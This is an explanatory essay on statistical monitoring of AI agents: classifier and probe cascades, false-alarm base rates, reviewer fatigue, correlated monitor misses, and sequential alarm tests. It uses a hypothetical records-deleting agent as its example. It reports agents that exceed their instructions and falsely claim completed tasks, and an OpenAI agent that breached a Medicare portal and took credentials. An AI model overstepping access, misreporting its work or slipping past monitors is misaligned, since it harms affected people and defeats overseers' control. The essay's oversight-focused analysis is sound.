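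For a complicated system, engineers may train a neural network to serve as B. The third condition can then fail in situations missing from the training data, or after the environment changes. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks this condition while the system runs. The monitor treats increases in B as evidence against the certificate and adds up the evidence with an e-process, which stays valid however often someone inspects it. If the certificate is sound, the chance of an alarm during a run stays below a limit the engineers choose beforehand.

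An alarm therefore means that the certificate no longer fits the system's behavior, not that the system is about to reach a forbidden state. If B correctly puts the risk at 2%, one run in 50 may reach a forbidden state without any sign that the certificate is wrong.

Cao and colleagues tested the monitor on a robot arm controlled by a learned model that takes camera images and written instructions. They introduced faults such as rotating the arm's movement commands or pushing its hand with a constant force. Without intervention, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs (46.11%). When alarms were set to stop the arm, this fell to 19 runs (10.56%). The monitor raised no alarms on runs without a fault.

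The stops prevented damage but did not help the robot finish its work. It completed 6.67% of the faulty runs without the stops and 5.56% with them. In some runs, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm. Cao and colleagues also chose a setting that favours early alarms, which by their formula raises the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27% per run. With the limit at 10%, the arm still left the workspace in 22.22% of runs.

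Applying this to the records agent would be difficult. A robot arm's state is a list of positions and speeds, while the records agent's state includes the conversation, the database and any scheduled jobs. To certify the tolerated rate, B would have to be no more than one in a million at the start of a typical session and at least 1 at a deletion. If a neural network's output were off by only one in 100,000 at the start, it could not be used to distinguish the tolerated rate from the feared one.

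### What the logs leave out

Suppose the company's logs contain 300 bulk edits and no wrongful deletions. Counting transitions gives a risk of zero, so the monitor would never act. By the rule of three, the true probability could still be as high as 1%.

ProbGuard avoids zero probabilities by adding one to the count of every transition that its designers consider possible. If "bulk edit" has two possible next states and the agent has visited it 300 times without a deletion, the estimated probability of a deletion is 1/302, or 0.33%. After 30 such visits, it would be 1/32, or 3.1%. The estimate depends more on how often the agent has visited a state than on how dangerous the state is, so a harmless state that appears rarely in the logs can look riskier than a dangerous one that appears often.

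Merging different situations into one state causes another error. Suppose the customer has approved the list of records in 90% of bulk edits, and these never go wrong. In the other 10%, the agent has made the list itself, and it wrongly deletes a record in 20% of them. The average risk is still 2%, so the monitor assigns that risk to every bulk edit. With a threshold of 5%, it would flag none of them, including the 50 sessions a month that have a 20% risk.

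The company could fix this by recording who made the list and splitting "bulk edit" into two states. But every extra yes-or-no fact can double the number of states. Twenty such facts give more than a million combinations, most of which would never appear in the logs. ProbGuard's guarantee covers errors from having too few runs, but not errors from leaving an important fact out of the states.

The logs also have to record what happened after each session. If they end with the last tool call, the model would assign session B no risk, no matter how many sessions it was trained on.

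A monitor's interventions change the behaviour it learned to predict. Suppose it stops every bulk edit, and the company retrains its predictive model each month on recent logs. The new logs contain no deletions caused by bulk edits, so the estimated risk falls, the monitor stops intervening, and the deletions return. If the monitor warns the agent instead, the agent may edit the records one at a time. The old logs may contain only simple requests handled that way, so they don't show how the agent handles complicated ones. A model that learns during use, as AgentGuard's does, is especially prone to this problem unless it records each intervention as part of the state.

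### Upper limits and enriched data

A more cautious monitor uses an upper limit on the probability of each dangerous transition instead of an estimate. After 300 bulk edits without a deletion, it would treat the risk as 1%, and after 30 it would treat it as about 10%. With a threshold of 1%, it would therefore intervene in any state with fewer than about 300 recorded visits, even if none had led to a deletion. This is reasonable if the monitor only makes a backup, but stopping the agent that often could make it useless. The limits must also be more conservative when the calculation combines many transitions, because each limit has its own chance of being wrong.

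Upper limits can also help verify the agent before release. Suppose every wrongful deletion passes through "bulk edit" and the company knows that 5% of sessions open a record. If 500 of 50,000 sessions that open a record go on to enter "bulk edit", about 2,000 realistic bulk edits without a wrongful deletion would show with 95% confidence that the overall rate is below one in a million. Testing whole sessions directly would take 3 million clean sessions. As with splitting, the saving disappears if some wrongful deletions take a route that the model leaves out.

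The company can get more bulk edits by starting simulated sessions in the "bulk edit" state. If the true risk is 2%, 5,000 of these sessions would produce about 100 wrongful deletions, enough to measure the risk to within about 10% of its value. Collecting 5,000 real bulk edits would take ten months, and about 100 customers would lose their records. The company doesn't have to reweight the simulated results, because it uses them only to estimate the chance that a bulk edit leads to a wrongful deletion. It estimates the chance of reaching a bulk edit from ordinary logs. But the simulated bulk edits must contain the same mix of situations as the real ones. If they all began with a list that the customer had approved, the test would show no wrongful deletions.

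The company can also run some simulated sessions with the monitor's interventions and some without. The sessions with interventions show how the agent responds to a warning. The others show the original risk, which no longer appears in the real logs because the monitor intervenes before violations happen.

Even a carefully trained predictor will miss some dangers, so it should not replace the rules. Ferrando recommends discarding predictions that prove unreliable and returning to ordinary rule checking. For the records agent, the predictor could add a backup or a pause, but it could never allow a deletion that the confirmation rule forbids. If it wrongly reported a low risk, the company would get no early warning, but the confirmation rule would still apply.

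## Setting alarms when almost every session is harmless

The confirmation rule can block a deletion that no customer has confirmed, but it can't determine whether "Yes, get rid of the old one" refers to an account or a phone number. For that, the company needs a monitor that judges meaning. Such a monitor will sometimes be wrong, and because almost every session is harmless, even a small false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than true ones.

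### From a score to an alarm

Engineers can train a *classifier*, a model that learns from labelled examples to score new cases. A *probe* is a very small classifier that reads the internal activations of the agent's language model. The agent has already computed these activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Engineers can also have a general-purpose language model read and judge each trajectory. This needs no training examples, but it can double the computation if the judge is as capable as the agent.

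*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The monitor acts when the probe's score exceeds a threshold, as with a predicted risk. The researchers chose thresholds that minimised a weighted sum of misses and false alarms on separate data, giving false alarms the most weight.

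Suppose the records agent is at its feared rate of ten deletions in a million monthly sessions, and a monitor scores each session from 0 to 1. With invented figures, the choice might look like this:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | True alarms a month | False alarms a month | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 1% | 9.8 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
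| 0.95 | 70% | 0.01% | 7 | 100 | 6.5% |
| 0.99 | 40% | 0.001% | 4 | 10 | 29% |

The same threshold can give very different results on different traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's study of filters against dangerous chemical and biological requests, reports flag rates of 1.5% on one set of harmless chemistry questions and 26% on a harder set. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. If the company sets its threshold using address changes, the monitor may raise many more false alarms on account merges, where deletions are most likely.

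### Why most alarms are false

Let p be the share of sessions that contain the target event, s the sensitivity and a the false-alarm rate. True alarms then make up sp of all sessions and false alarms a(1 − p), so

precision = sp / [sp + a(1 − p)].

If one in 100,000 sessions involves a deletion (p), and the monitor catches 90% of deletions (s) and flags 0.1% of harmless sessions (a), it raises nine true alarms and about 1,000 false ones a month, a precision of 0.9%. Catching every deletion would raise precision only to 1%. If the agent improves to its tolerated deletion rate, precision falls to 0.09%, because there are fewer deletions to find and about as many harmless sessions.

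If harmful sessions occurred at the feared rate, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 9 in a million for half the alarms to be true. By the rule of three, showing that the false-alarm rate is below 10 in a million takes about 300,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm. A monitor with a true rate of 9 in a million would pass that test only about 7% of the time, so the company would need either a much better monitor or a longer test.

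*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about programs that search computer logs for break-ins. Its example is a small office that produces a million log entries a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even a detector that catches all 20 needs a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. If it caught only 70% of the intrusive entries, 58% of its alarms would still be true, but if its false-alarm rate instead rose to one in 1,000, only about 2% would be.

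Ordinary tests can hide this problem because they contain so many failures. In *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting agents that go beyond their instructions, a language-model judge caught 95.4% of the bad trajectories and flagged 5.6% of the good ones. Since 8.1% of the trajectories were bad, 60% of its alarms were true. If only one session in 100,000 were bad, the same judge would raise about 5,900 false alarms for each true one.

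A false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per call or per session. If a monitor checks all 50 tool calls in a session and has an independent 0.4% chance of flagging each harmless call, about 18% of harmless sessions will contain a false alarm. To keep the rate per session below 10 in a million, the rate per call would have to be below about 0.2 in a million.

### Cheap screening before costlier review

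The usual way to reduce false alarms affordably is to run a cheap monitor on every session and a better one only on the sessions the first one flags. These cascades save money, but a dangerous session is caught only if both monitors flag it, so the second monitor adds its own misses to those of the first.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the first stage gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning, and a second stage reasons about the actions that the first one flags. The first stage alone flagged 8.5% of harmless tool calls and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With both stages, false alarms fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%. The second stage therefore cleared about 95% of the false alarms and about 11% of the dangerous actions that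 reached it.

The first stage may use most of the compute, because it runs on everything. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic filter whose first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as its second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the second stage on everything takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the first stage uses 77% of that. When the researchers replaced the first stage with a probe that needed almost no compute and passed on 5.5% of traffic, the total fell to about 0.055 units, about an eighth as much.

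The table compares four versions of the filter. Compute is relative to the earliest version, and the last column gives the share of ordinary queries that each version refused.

| Version | Computing cost | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
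| Probe, then a probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The last figure comes from a month of real traffic, December 2025 to January 2026, while the filter ran in the background. Earlier published figures for Anthropic's filters were 0.38% for refusals and about 23% for added compute. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) puts the added compute for the improved filters at about 1%. A refusal rate of 0.05% is very low for a chatbot, but at that rate a monitor would still flag 500 of the records agent's sessions a month.

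Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds instead of one. Their system accepts the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high, and runs a language model only for scores in between. It made fewer errors than the language model alone and cost about a fiftieth as much, though the error bars were wide.

Monitoring an agent can take more computing power than filtering a chatbot because an agent's trajectories are long. OpenAI monitors all tool use by outside customers of Astra, its flagship model, for signs of misalignment. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on computer chips for language models, cites OpenAI's statement that this monitoring takes significant computing power, but gives no figure.

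### Matching the threshold to the response

The best threshold depends on the harm the company wants to prevent and on how it responds to an alarm. If responding costs C and prevents a loss of L, it is worthwhile when the chance of the harmful event in that session exceeds C/L.

Suppose a wrongful deletion costs the company $10,000 and a timely response avoids the whole loss. Copying a record costs one cent, so it is worthwhile whenever the risk of a wrongful deletion exceeds one in a million. At the feared rate, the average session is ten times riskier than that, so the company should copy the records in every session without waiting for an alarm. A ten-minute review costs $10 and is worthwhile above a risk of one in 1,000. Stopping a session might cost $500 in lost business, which is worthwhile only above a risk of one in 20.

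A precision of 0.9% can therefore be good enough for human review. At a threshold of 0.8, the company spends about $10,000 a month to prevent losses of $90,000. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would add about 9,000 alarms and $90,000 in review costs, and catch less than one more deletion. The company has to weigh the costs and benefits of these extra alarms separately, because averaging over all alarms makes the lower threshold look almost worthwhile.

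This calculation requires a probability, and a monitor's score usually isn't one. If half the training examples contained deletions, a score of 0.9 may mean a 90% chance of deletion in similar data, but a far smaller chance in real traffic, where deletions are rare. The company can correct for this by taking the odds of a deletion in real traffic and multiplying them by how many times as likely a deletion is to trigger an alarm as a harmless session. At the example monitor's threshold of 0.8, that ratio is 900, so an alarm raises the odds of a deletion from 1 in 100,000 to 900 in 100,000.

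Auto mode can tolerate false alarms on 0.4% of calls because a blocked agent is told why and usually finds another way to do the task. Auto mode asks the user for help only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic later designed the classifier never to approve the most serious actions, such as sending secrets to an outside party, regardless of what the user has asked for.

### How much people can review

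Reviewing 1,000 alarms a month at ten minutes each takes about 170 hours, roughly one employee's full-time work. It is also hard to do well, since only about one alarm in 112 is real. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but studies of power stations and factories suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings are false.

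Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how often people miss dangerous actions. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with an agent that asked for permission to run commands. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

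The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than the records agent's reviewers would have. But those reviewers will also read long runs of harmless cases, and the company should check how many deletions they miss by mixing simulated ones into their work without telling them which sessions are simulated.

If the company can review only a fixed number of sessions, it can start with those that score highest. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tests this on sessions in which an agent falsely claims to have completed a task. Reviewing the 10% of sessions that a simple detector ranked highest would find 72% of these false claims, compared with 13% for the best language-model judge. Half the flagged sessions contained false claims, but such claims were common in this test, and the figures imply that they occurred in about 7% of all sessions.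 For an event that occurs in one in 100,000 sessions, a detector with the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate would flag about 54,000 harmless sessions a month to catch seven deletions.

Another approach is to train a second model to remove likely false alarms before review. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) proposes drawing this model's examples of harmless behaviour from sessions that the monitor confidently rates as safe. But the harmless sessions that trigger alarms may look quite different from those.

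Sorting alarms by severity also helps. IT Brief Australia reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's monitor for its employees' coding agents had produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts from tens of millions of trajectories in five months, and no highest-severity alerts from real use. A small team can read 1,000 alerts. Many of them came from OpenAI's red-teaming, so the number of real problems was smaller.

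### Monitors that miss the same sessions

A company can use a second monitor to catch deletions that the first one misses. If each misses 10% of deletions and either can raise an alarm, only 1% get past both, provided that the misses are independent. As with a model that checks the agent's work, the second monitor must still miss only 10% of the deletions that the first one misses. If it misses half of those, 5% of all deletions get past both. If it misses all of them, 10% do, and the second monitor adds no protection. At the feared rate of 120 deletions a year, both monitors would miss about one, six or twelve a year in these three cases.

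Anthropic's experiment allows a direct check, because the company ran auto mode on the same dangerous commands as the testers:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding a tester's judgement to auto mode would have reduced missed commands only from 116 to 110. If the misses had been independent, about 100 commands would have got past both. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked and only 5.2% of those it allowed, a larger difference than chance would usually produce.

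Monitors that work in different ways may share fewer mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attempted attacks, a probe's scores agreed less closely with those of a separate classifier than the scores of two separate classifiers agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also worked better than combining the two classifiers.

The company can also raise precision by using two monitors and responding only when both flag a session. If each performed like the one in the example and their errors were independent, false alarms would fall from 1,000 a month to one and precision would rise to 89%, although sensitivity would fall to 81%. But their false alarms are unlikely to be independent, because almost any monitor would flag certain harmless sessions, such as an approved deletion of 50 old accounts. If the second monitor also flagged one in five of the first one's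 false alarms, 200 would remain.

To measure how much the monitors' misses overlap, the company needs examples of deletions that the first monitor missed. At the rate the company fears, the records agent would produce one such deletion a month, and the company might not find out about it.

### How few real events a sensitivity figure rests on

Harmless sessions are plentiful, so developers can measure false-alarm rates fairly well. Anthropic measured a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls, with an exact 95% interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%. Its 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real dangerous actions, about nine of which were missed, so the interval is much wider, at 8% to 30%.

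Those 52 actions may also be easier to detect than most dangerous actions. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the test could not include dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

Developers therefore add staged or synthetic cases, and the results depend heavily on which cases they choose. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), an independent study, tested auto mode on tasks where the user's goal was clear but it was unclear how much the user had permitted. According to a summary by BestHub, auto mode missed 115 of 142 dangerous actions.

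| Test of auto mode | Dangerous cases | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions by employees' agents | 52 | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands shown to testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Actions in ambiguous tasks | 142 | 81% |

Some of the misses in the last row were file edits that never reach the classifier. Among the actions that did reach it, the miss rate was still 70.3%. The 81% figure is not an estimate for ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately made every task ambiguous and a language model labelled the actions, with some human checking. Anthropic had also changed the classifier before running the test with 1,053 commands.

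The ambiguous tasks may be the most relevant to the records agent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. Similarly, it is unclear what the customer who says "Yes, get rid of the old one" has agreed to. The company would need test cases with unclear consent, because a result of 89% on obviously dangerous commands would be little indication of how well the classifier handles such cases.

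Published figures for other monitors have similar gaps. OpenAI says its internal monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, but this result covers only cases that people could spot. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rely on synthetic attacks to test their monitors of internal agents. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag these attacks, but not how many attacks reach a human reviewer after later filters discard some alerts.

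A monitor that raises few alerts could support a strong claim about how rare serious events are if its sensitivity were known. Suppose it catches at least half of all serious events and finds none in 10 million sessions. By the rule of three, the event rate is below 3/(0.5 × 10 million), or 0.6 per million sessions. If the sensitivity could be as low as 1%, the limit rises to 30 per million.

### Why the flag rate is not the failure rate

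At the feared rate, the example monitor flags about 1,009 sessions in a million. Reporting this as the failure rate would overstate the true rate by a factor of 100. Rogan and Gladen (1978) described the same error in medicine in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* and gave a correction, which researchers now apply to language-model judges.

The flag rate f includes both true and false alarms:

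f = sp + a(1 − p).

Solving for p gives

p = (f − a)/(s − a).

With f at 1,009 in a million, a at 1,000 in a million and s at 90%, the correction gives about 10 in a million, which is right, but only because the example assumes an exact value for a. Suppose the company measured a on 100,000 harmless sessions and found 100 false alarms. The 95% interval for a would then be about 814 to 1,216 in a million. The corrected estimate is about 220 deletions a month at the lower end and minus 230 at the upper end.

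The feared rate would produce only eight more flags a month than the tolerated rate. To measure the false-alarm rate precisely enough to detect that difference, the company would need about 60 million sessions known to be harmless. Even then, the number of flags would vary by about 32 from month to month by chance. The correction also assumes that sensitivity and the false-alarm rate stay the same across all the traffic.

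Studies have already reached this limit. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a judge's false-alarm rate as 3 in 94, or 3.2%. Whenever the judge flagged less than 3.2% of cases, the corrected estimate would have been negative, so the paper set it to zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged nothing in a batch of conversations with agents that handled transactions, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. No correction can recover those defects from a flag rate of zero.

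Other corrections start from a random sample that people have labelled and use the judge's flags to refine the result. This can be more stable for a common failure, but for the records agent, a sample of 10,000 labelled sessions has a 90% chance of containing no deletions, which leaves nothing to refine.

It is better for people to check every flagged session against the definition of the target event. Barring reviewers' mistakes, this removes the false alarms, so the company no longer needs to know a. If reviewers confirm nine deletions and the monitor's sensitivity is 90%, the estimated total is 9/0.9, or ten. But if the true sensitivity is 19%, as in the test with ambiguous tasks, the total is about 47.

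To check for missed deletions, reviewers must also examine a random sample of the sessions that the monitor didn't flag. They would need to review about 300,000 of these without finding a deletion to show that fewer than one in 100,000 contains one. If deletions can occur only in the 10,000 sessions a month that involve a risky request, reviewers could sample only from that group, and about 3,000 reviews without a deletion would be enough. As in testing, though, this sample would miss deletions that happen another way.

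## Tracking the failure rate after release

Once the records agent is in use, reviewers confirm its wrongful deletions one at a time, perhaps weeks apart. The company wants to know quickly if the rate is above one in a million, so it will check the count often, but ordinary statistical tests are designed for a single check.

### Why a daily test raises false alarms

In an ordinary significance test, the company calculates a *p-value*, the chance of seeing at least this many deletions if the agent were causing them at the tolerated rate. It raises an alarm if the p-value is below 5%. A single test gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time.

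If the company repeats the test every day on all sessions so far, each test is another chance for a false alarm. One deletion on the first day, after about 33,000 sessions, has a p-value of 3.3%, so it would raise an alarm by itself. So would two deletions in the first ten days or three in the first 24. An agent exactly at the tolerated rate has about a 15% chance of setting off an alarm within 14 weeks. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a false alarm is certain if someone keeps checking a p-value forever.

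Medical researchers face the same problem when they check a trial's results before it ends. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated trials with 20 such checks. Under rules that didn't correct for the repeated checks, 13% to 15% of trials of a useless treatment ended with a false finding that it worked, instead of the intended 2.5%.

### Wald's likelihood ratio

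Abraham Wald's sequential test, published in 1945, compares two specific rates. The evidence is a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the data so far at the feared rate divided by its probability at the tolerated rate. It starts at 1. A deletion is ten times as likely at the feared rate, so each one multiplies the evidence by 10. A clean session is slightly less likely at the feared rate, so it multiplies the evidence by

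(1 − 1/100,000) / (1 − 1/1,000,000),

which shrinks it by about 9 millionths. After n sessions with D deletions, the evidence is therefore about

10^D × e^(−0.000009n).

Suppose the company raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 100. If the agent deletes records in sessions 90,000, 150,000 and 240,000, the evidence just after each deletion is about 4.4, 26 and 115, so the company raises the alarm after the third.

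At the feared rate, the natural logarithm of the evidence rises by about 14 millionths per session on average. At that pace, it reaches ln 100, or 4.6, after roughly 330,000 sessions, which take ten days and include three to four deletions. The true average is nearer 395,000 sessions and four deletions, because the last deletion usually raises the evidence well above 100.

Wald's test also has a lower limit, at which the tester accepts the tolerated rate and stops. If that limit is 1/100, the test of the records agent would reach it after 512,000 sessions without a deletion. A lower limit is useful in a trial before full release, but a company monitoring a working agent has no reason to stop.

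The choice of the two rates affects which failure rates the test can detect. If the agent's true rate is three in a million, three times the limit, the deletions multiply the evidence by about 1,000 per million sessions, while the clean sessions divide it by about 8,100. The evidence therefore tends to fall, and the company will probably never get an alarm. The evidence tends to rise only if the true rate is above about 3.9 in a million. A test built to detect three in a million would work, but it would take nearly four months and about a dozen deletions.

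### E-processes and Ville's inequality

The company can check this evidence as often as it likes. If the agent fails at exactly the tolerated rate, the next session multiplies the evidence by 1 on average, because the rare tenfold increases balance the many small decreases. If the agent fails less often, the average is below 1.

The evidence therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 in a game that is fair or worse. If the gambler stops on reaching $100, the average amount held still cannot rise above $1, so the chance of ever reaching $100 is at most 1 in 100. In general, by *Ville's inequality* (1939), the chance that the evidence ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The same argument gives the limit on risk from a barrier certificate.

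An *e-process* is a non-negative running measure whose expected value is at most 1 whenever someone chooses to stop, if the hypothesis being tested is true. The likelihood ratio is the simplest example. An average of e-processes is also an e-process, so a company that doesn't know how high the agent's failure rate might become can average tests for rates of three, ten and 30 in a million. The alarm then sounds if any one of the three tests reaches 300.

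This freedom can make a real effect harder to detect. In Sokolova and Sokolov's simulation, an e-process detected a real effect in 72.3% of trials, while a rule designed for exactly 20 planned looks detected it in 86.1%. The e-process had the advantage when the simulated researchers checked continuously, which is closer to how the company would monitor its agent.

### A change at an unknown time

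A likelihood ratio that starts on release day reacts slowly to later changes in the failure rate. Suppose the agent runs at the tolerated rate for six months, and then a model update raises it to the feared rate. By the time of the update, the ratio has typically fallen to about e^(−40). Getting it from there to 100 would take more than three months and about 32 deletions.

The *CUSUM* (cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, avoids this by never letting the evidence fall below 1. For the records agent, an alarm level of 100 means that the alarm sounds if there are three deletions within 256,000 sessions, four within 512,000, five within 768,000, and so on.

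The table gives exact averages for three alarm levels, starting from evidence of 1.

| Alarm level | Time to a false alarm at the tolerated rate | Sessions to an alarm at the feared rate | Deletions by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 month | 100,000 | 1 |
| 100 | 38 months | 338,000 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 27 years | 488,000 | 4.9 |

Ville's limit no longer applies, because a CUSUM that runs long enough is certain to raise a false alarm. The company can only choose the average time between false alarms.

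Zhou, Vossler and colleagues keep the limit on false alarms by running tests that start at different times and adding up their evidence, with weights that sum to 1. Suppose the company starts a test every month and gives the k-th test a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)). The test that starts in the seventh month has a weight of 1/56, so its evidence has to reach 5,600 to raise an alarm by itself. At the feared rate, this takes about 680,000 sessions and seven deletions. That is about twice as long as the CUSUM takes, but the chance of ever having a false alarm stays at 1%.

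### Choosing cases as the evidence comes in

An alarm does not show which requests are causing the deletions. Reviewers will look where they suspect trouble and change direction as they learn more, which invalidates most statistical tests. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues designed a test for this kind of audit. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs on which the system scores below a chosen threshold and which makes up at least a set share of all inputs (5% in their experiments). The auditor picks a group, examines one case from it, and uses the result to choose the next. If no failure mode exists, no choice can be expected to increase the evidence for one, so the test stays valid however the auditor chooses.

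A separate e-process tests whether the auditor's own strategy will find a failure mode within a fixed number of cases. The system passes the audit if there is strong evidence that the strategy will not. Provably, no valid test can do better than chance at declaring a pass before the auditor has examined that many cases.

In one experiment, an automated auditor tested a program that extracts facts such as housing problems from clinical notes. The program agreed with human labels 88% of the time overall, above the 83% threshold, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without labels identifying them. In a simulation with science questions, an auditor told the weak subject in advance could detect the problem by checking as few as 15 to 25 cases. Auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed faulty systems, so a pass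 is weak evidence of reliability unless the auditor is good at finding failures.

These failure modes are far more common than the records agent's deletions. The agent's reviewers could use the method to find a kind of request that often leads to unconfirmed deletion attempts, but they could not use it, or red-teaming, to estimate the overall rate of such attempts.

### When the alarms never stop

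Ville's limit assumes that each session has at most a one-in-a-million chance of a deletion, whatever happened in earlier sessions. Suppose instead that a faulty software change occurs once every three months and destroys three customers' records within an hour. The average is still one deletion a month, but each batch multiplies the evidence by 1,000, and the CUSUM raises an alarm every time. The company could count each batch as one incident, but it would then need to set a tolerated rate for incidents.

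Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, report a severe example of this problem. They studied a small program that continuously corrected the forecasts of three large models on real electricity, traffic and weather data. A monitor based on Ville's inequality tracked the program's errors and raised an alarm when their pattern seemed to change. Its guarantee holds only if the errors are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. In that case, at most about seven of the 135 runs would have contained an alarm. Instead, every run contained between 18 and 1,340 alarms.

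The monitor raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs on artificial exchangeable data, so its statistical method was not at fault. But when Han and Qu ran the whole correcting program on artificial data that contained no change, all 60 runs raised alarms. The program learned from its own errors, so each error depended on earlier ones. Replacing the monitor with a CUSUM version didn't help, even with an alarm level of 100,000.

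The automatic response to each alarm then caused the damage by making the correcting program adapt faster and partly reset its estimate of its own uncertainty. During a difficult stretch of the weather data, alarms every five to ten steps kept this response switched on. With one forecasting model, the peak error was about 12 times what it was without the monitor. With the other two, the program's errors grew out of control in all six runs. A simple rule that limited the influence of isolated outliers provided most of the benefit without needing a statistical guarantee.

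Han and Qu recommend that anyone who claims such a guarantee also report how often the installed monitor raises alarms when nothing is wrong. For the records agent, the company could measure this by replaying its logs from a quiet period. It should also choose a response that does little harm if the alarm is false. Copying records is safer than automatically replacing the agent with an older version, which might have its own faults.

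### Near misses and precursors

Even a perfect alarm on the failure rate goes off only after three or four customers have lost their records. To get a warning before the harm, the company has to count other events, such as near misses and precursors. A *near miss* is an event that would have become the target event if a safeguard or luck had not prevented it. A *precursor* is an earlier event that makes the target event more likely.

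For the records agent, unconfirmed attempts to delete a record are both. If the database blocks 99 of every 100 attempts, as before, they occur in one session in 10,000 at the tolerated rate and one in 1,000 at the feared rate. At the feared rate, the same likelihood ratio reaches 100 after about four attempts in 4,000 sessions, or about three hours of traffic. The chance that a deletion has happened by then is only about 4%. An agent may retry a blocked call several times, so the company should count sessions with an attempt rather than individual attempts.

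The connection between the two rates is

deletions = attempts × share that get through + deletions without an attempt.

The company needs evidence about both of the other terms. If a database change lets 10% of attempts through instead of 1%, deletions become ten times as frequent while attempts stay the same. If nine of every ten deletions happen through closed accounts, as in session B, only one in ten begins with an attempt. An agent at the feared rate would then make no more attempts than an agent at the tolerated rate whose deletions all began with attempts, so the alarm would never sound.

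Past deletions can show how many began with an attempt, but there are few of them. Even if all three known deletions began with an attempt, the true share could be as low as 37% at 95% confidence. Simulated deletions can enlarge the sample, provided they include the ways real deletions happen.

The count of attempts can also stop predicting deletions once the company tries to lower it. If engineers reduce attempts by telling the agent to close unwanted accounts instead of deleting them, the count will fall while the purge job destroys more records. The company therefore still has to count confirmed deletions, although that count is too slow to be the main alarm.

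### Events that nobody has found yet

A rate alarm also assumes that the company learns about each deletion promptly. A case from Australia shows how long this can take. On 18 June 2026, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions gained access to non-public parts of a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurer. It ran commands on the server and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, but no individual patient or client records. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent was an internal, experimental model without the full set of safeguards.

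OpenAI found the breach in August, while reviewing earlier activity after its agents' attack on the software company Hugging Face. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in Australia's parliament, dates the first internal record to no later than 12 August, 55 days after the breach. OpenAI reported the breach on 10 September, 84 days after it happened, in an email to a public address for security tips. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, did not see the email for almost 36 hours. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that the prime minister also wanted investigators to find out why the government's systems had missed the breach.

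OpenAI's assessment of the severity also changed. In the September email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the later list of what the model retrieved includes credentials. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its handling of the response.

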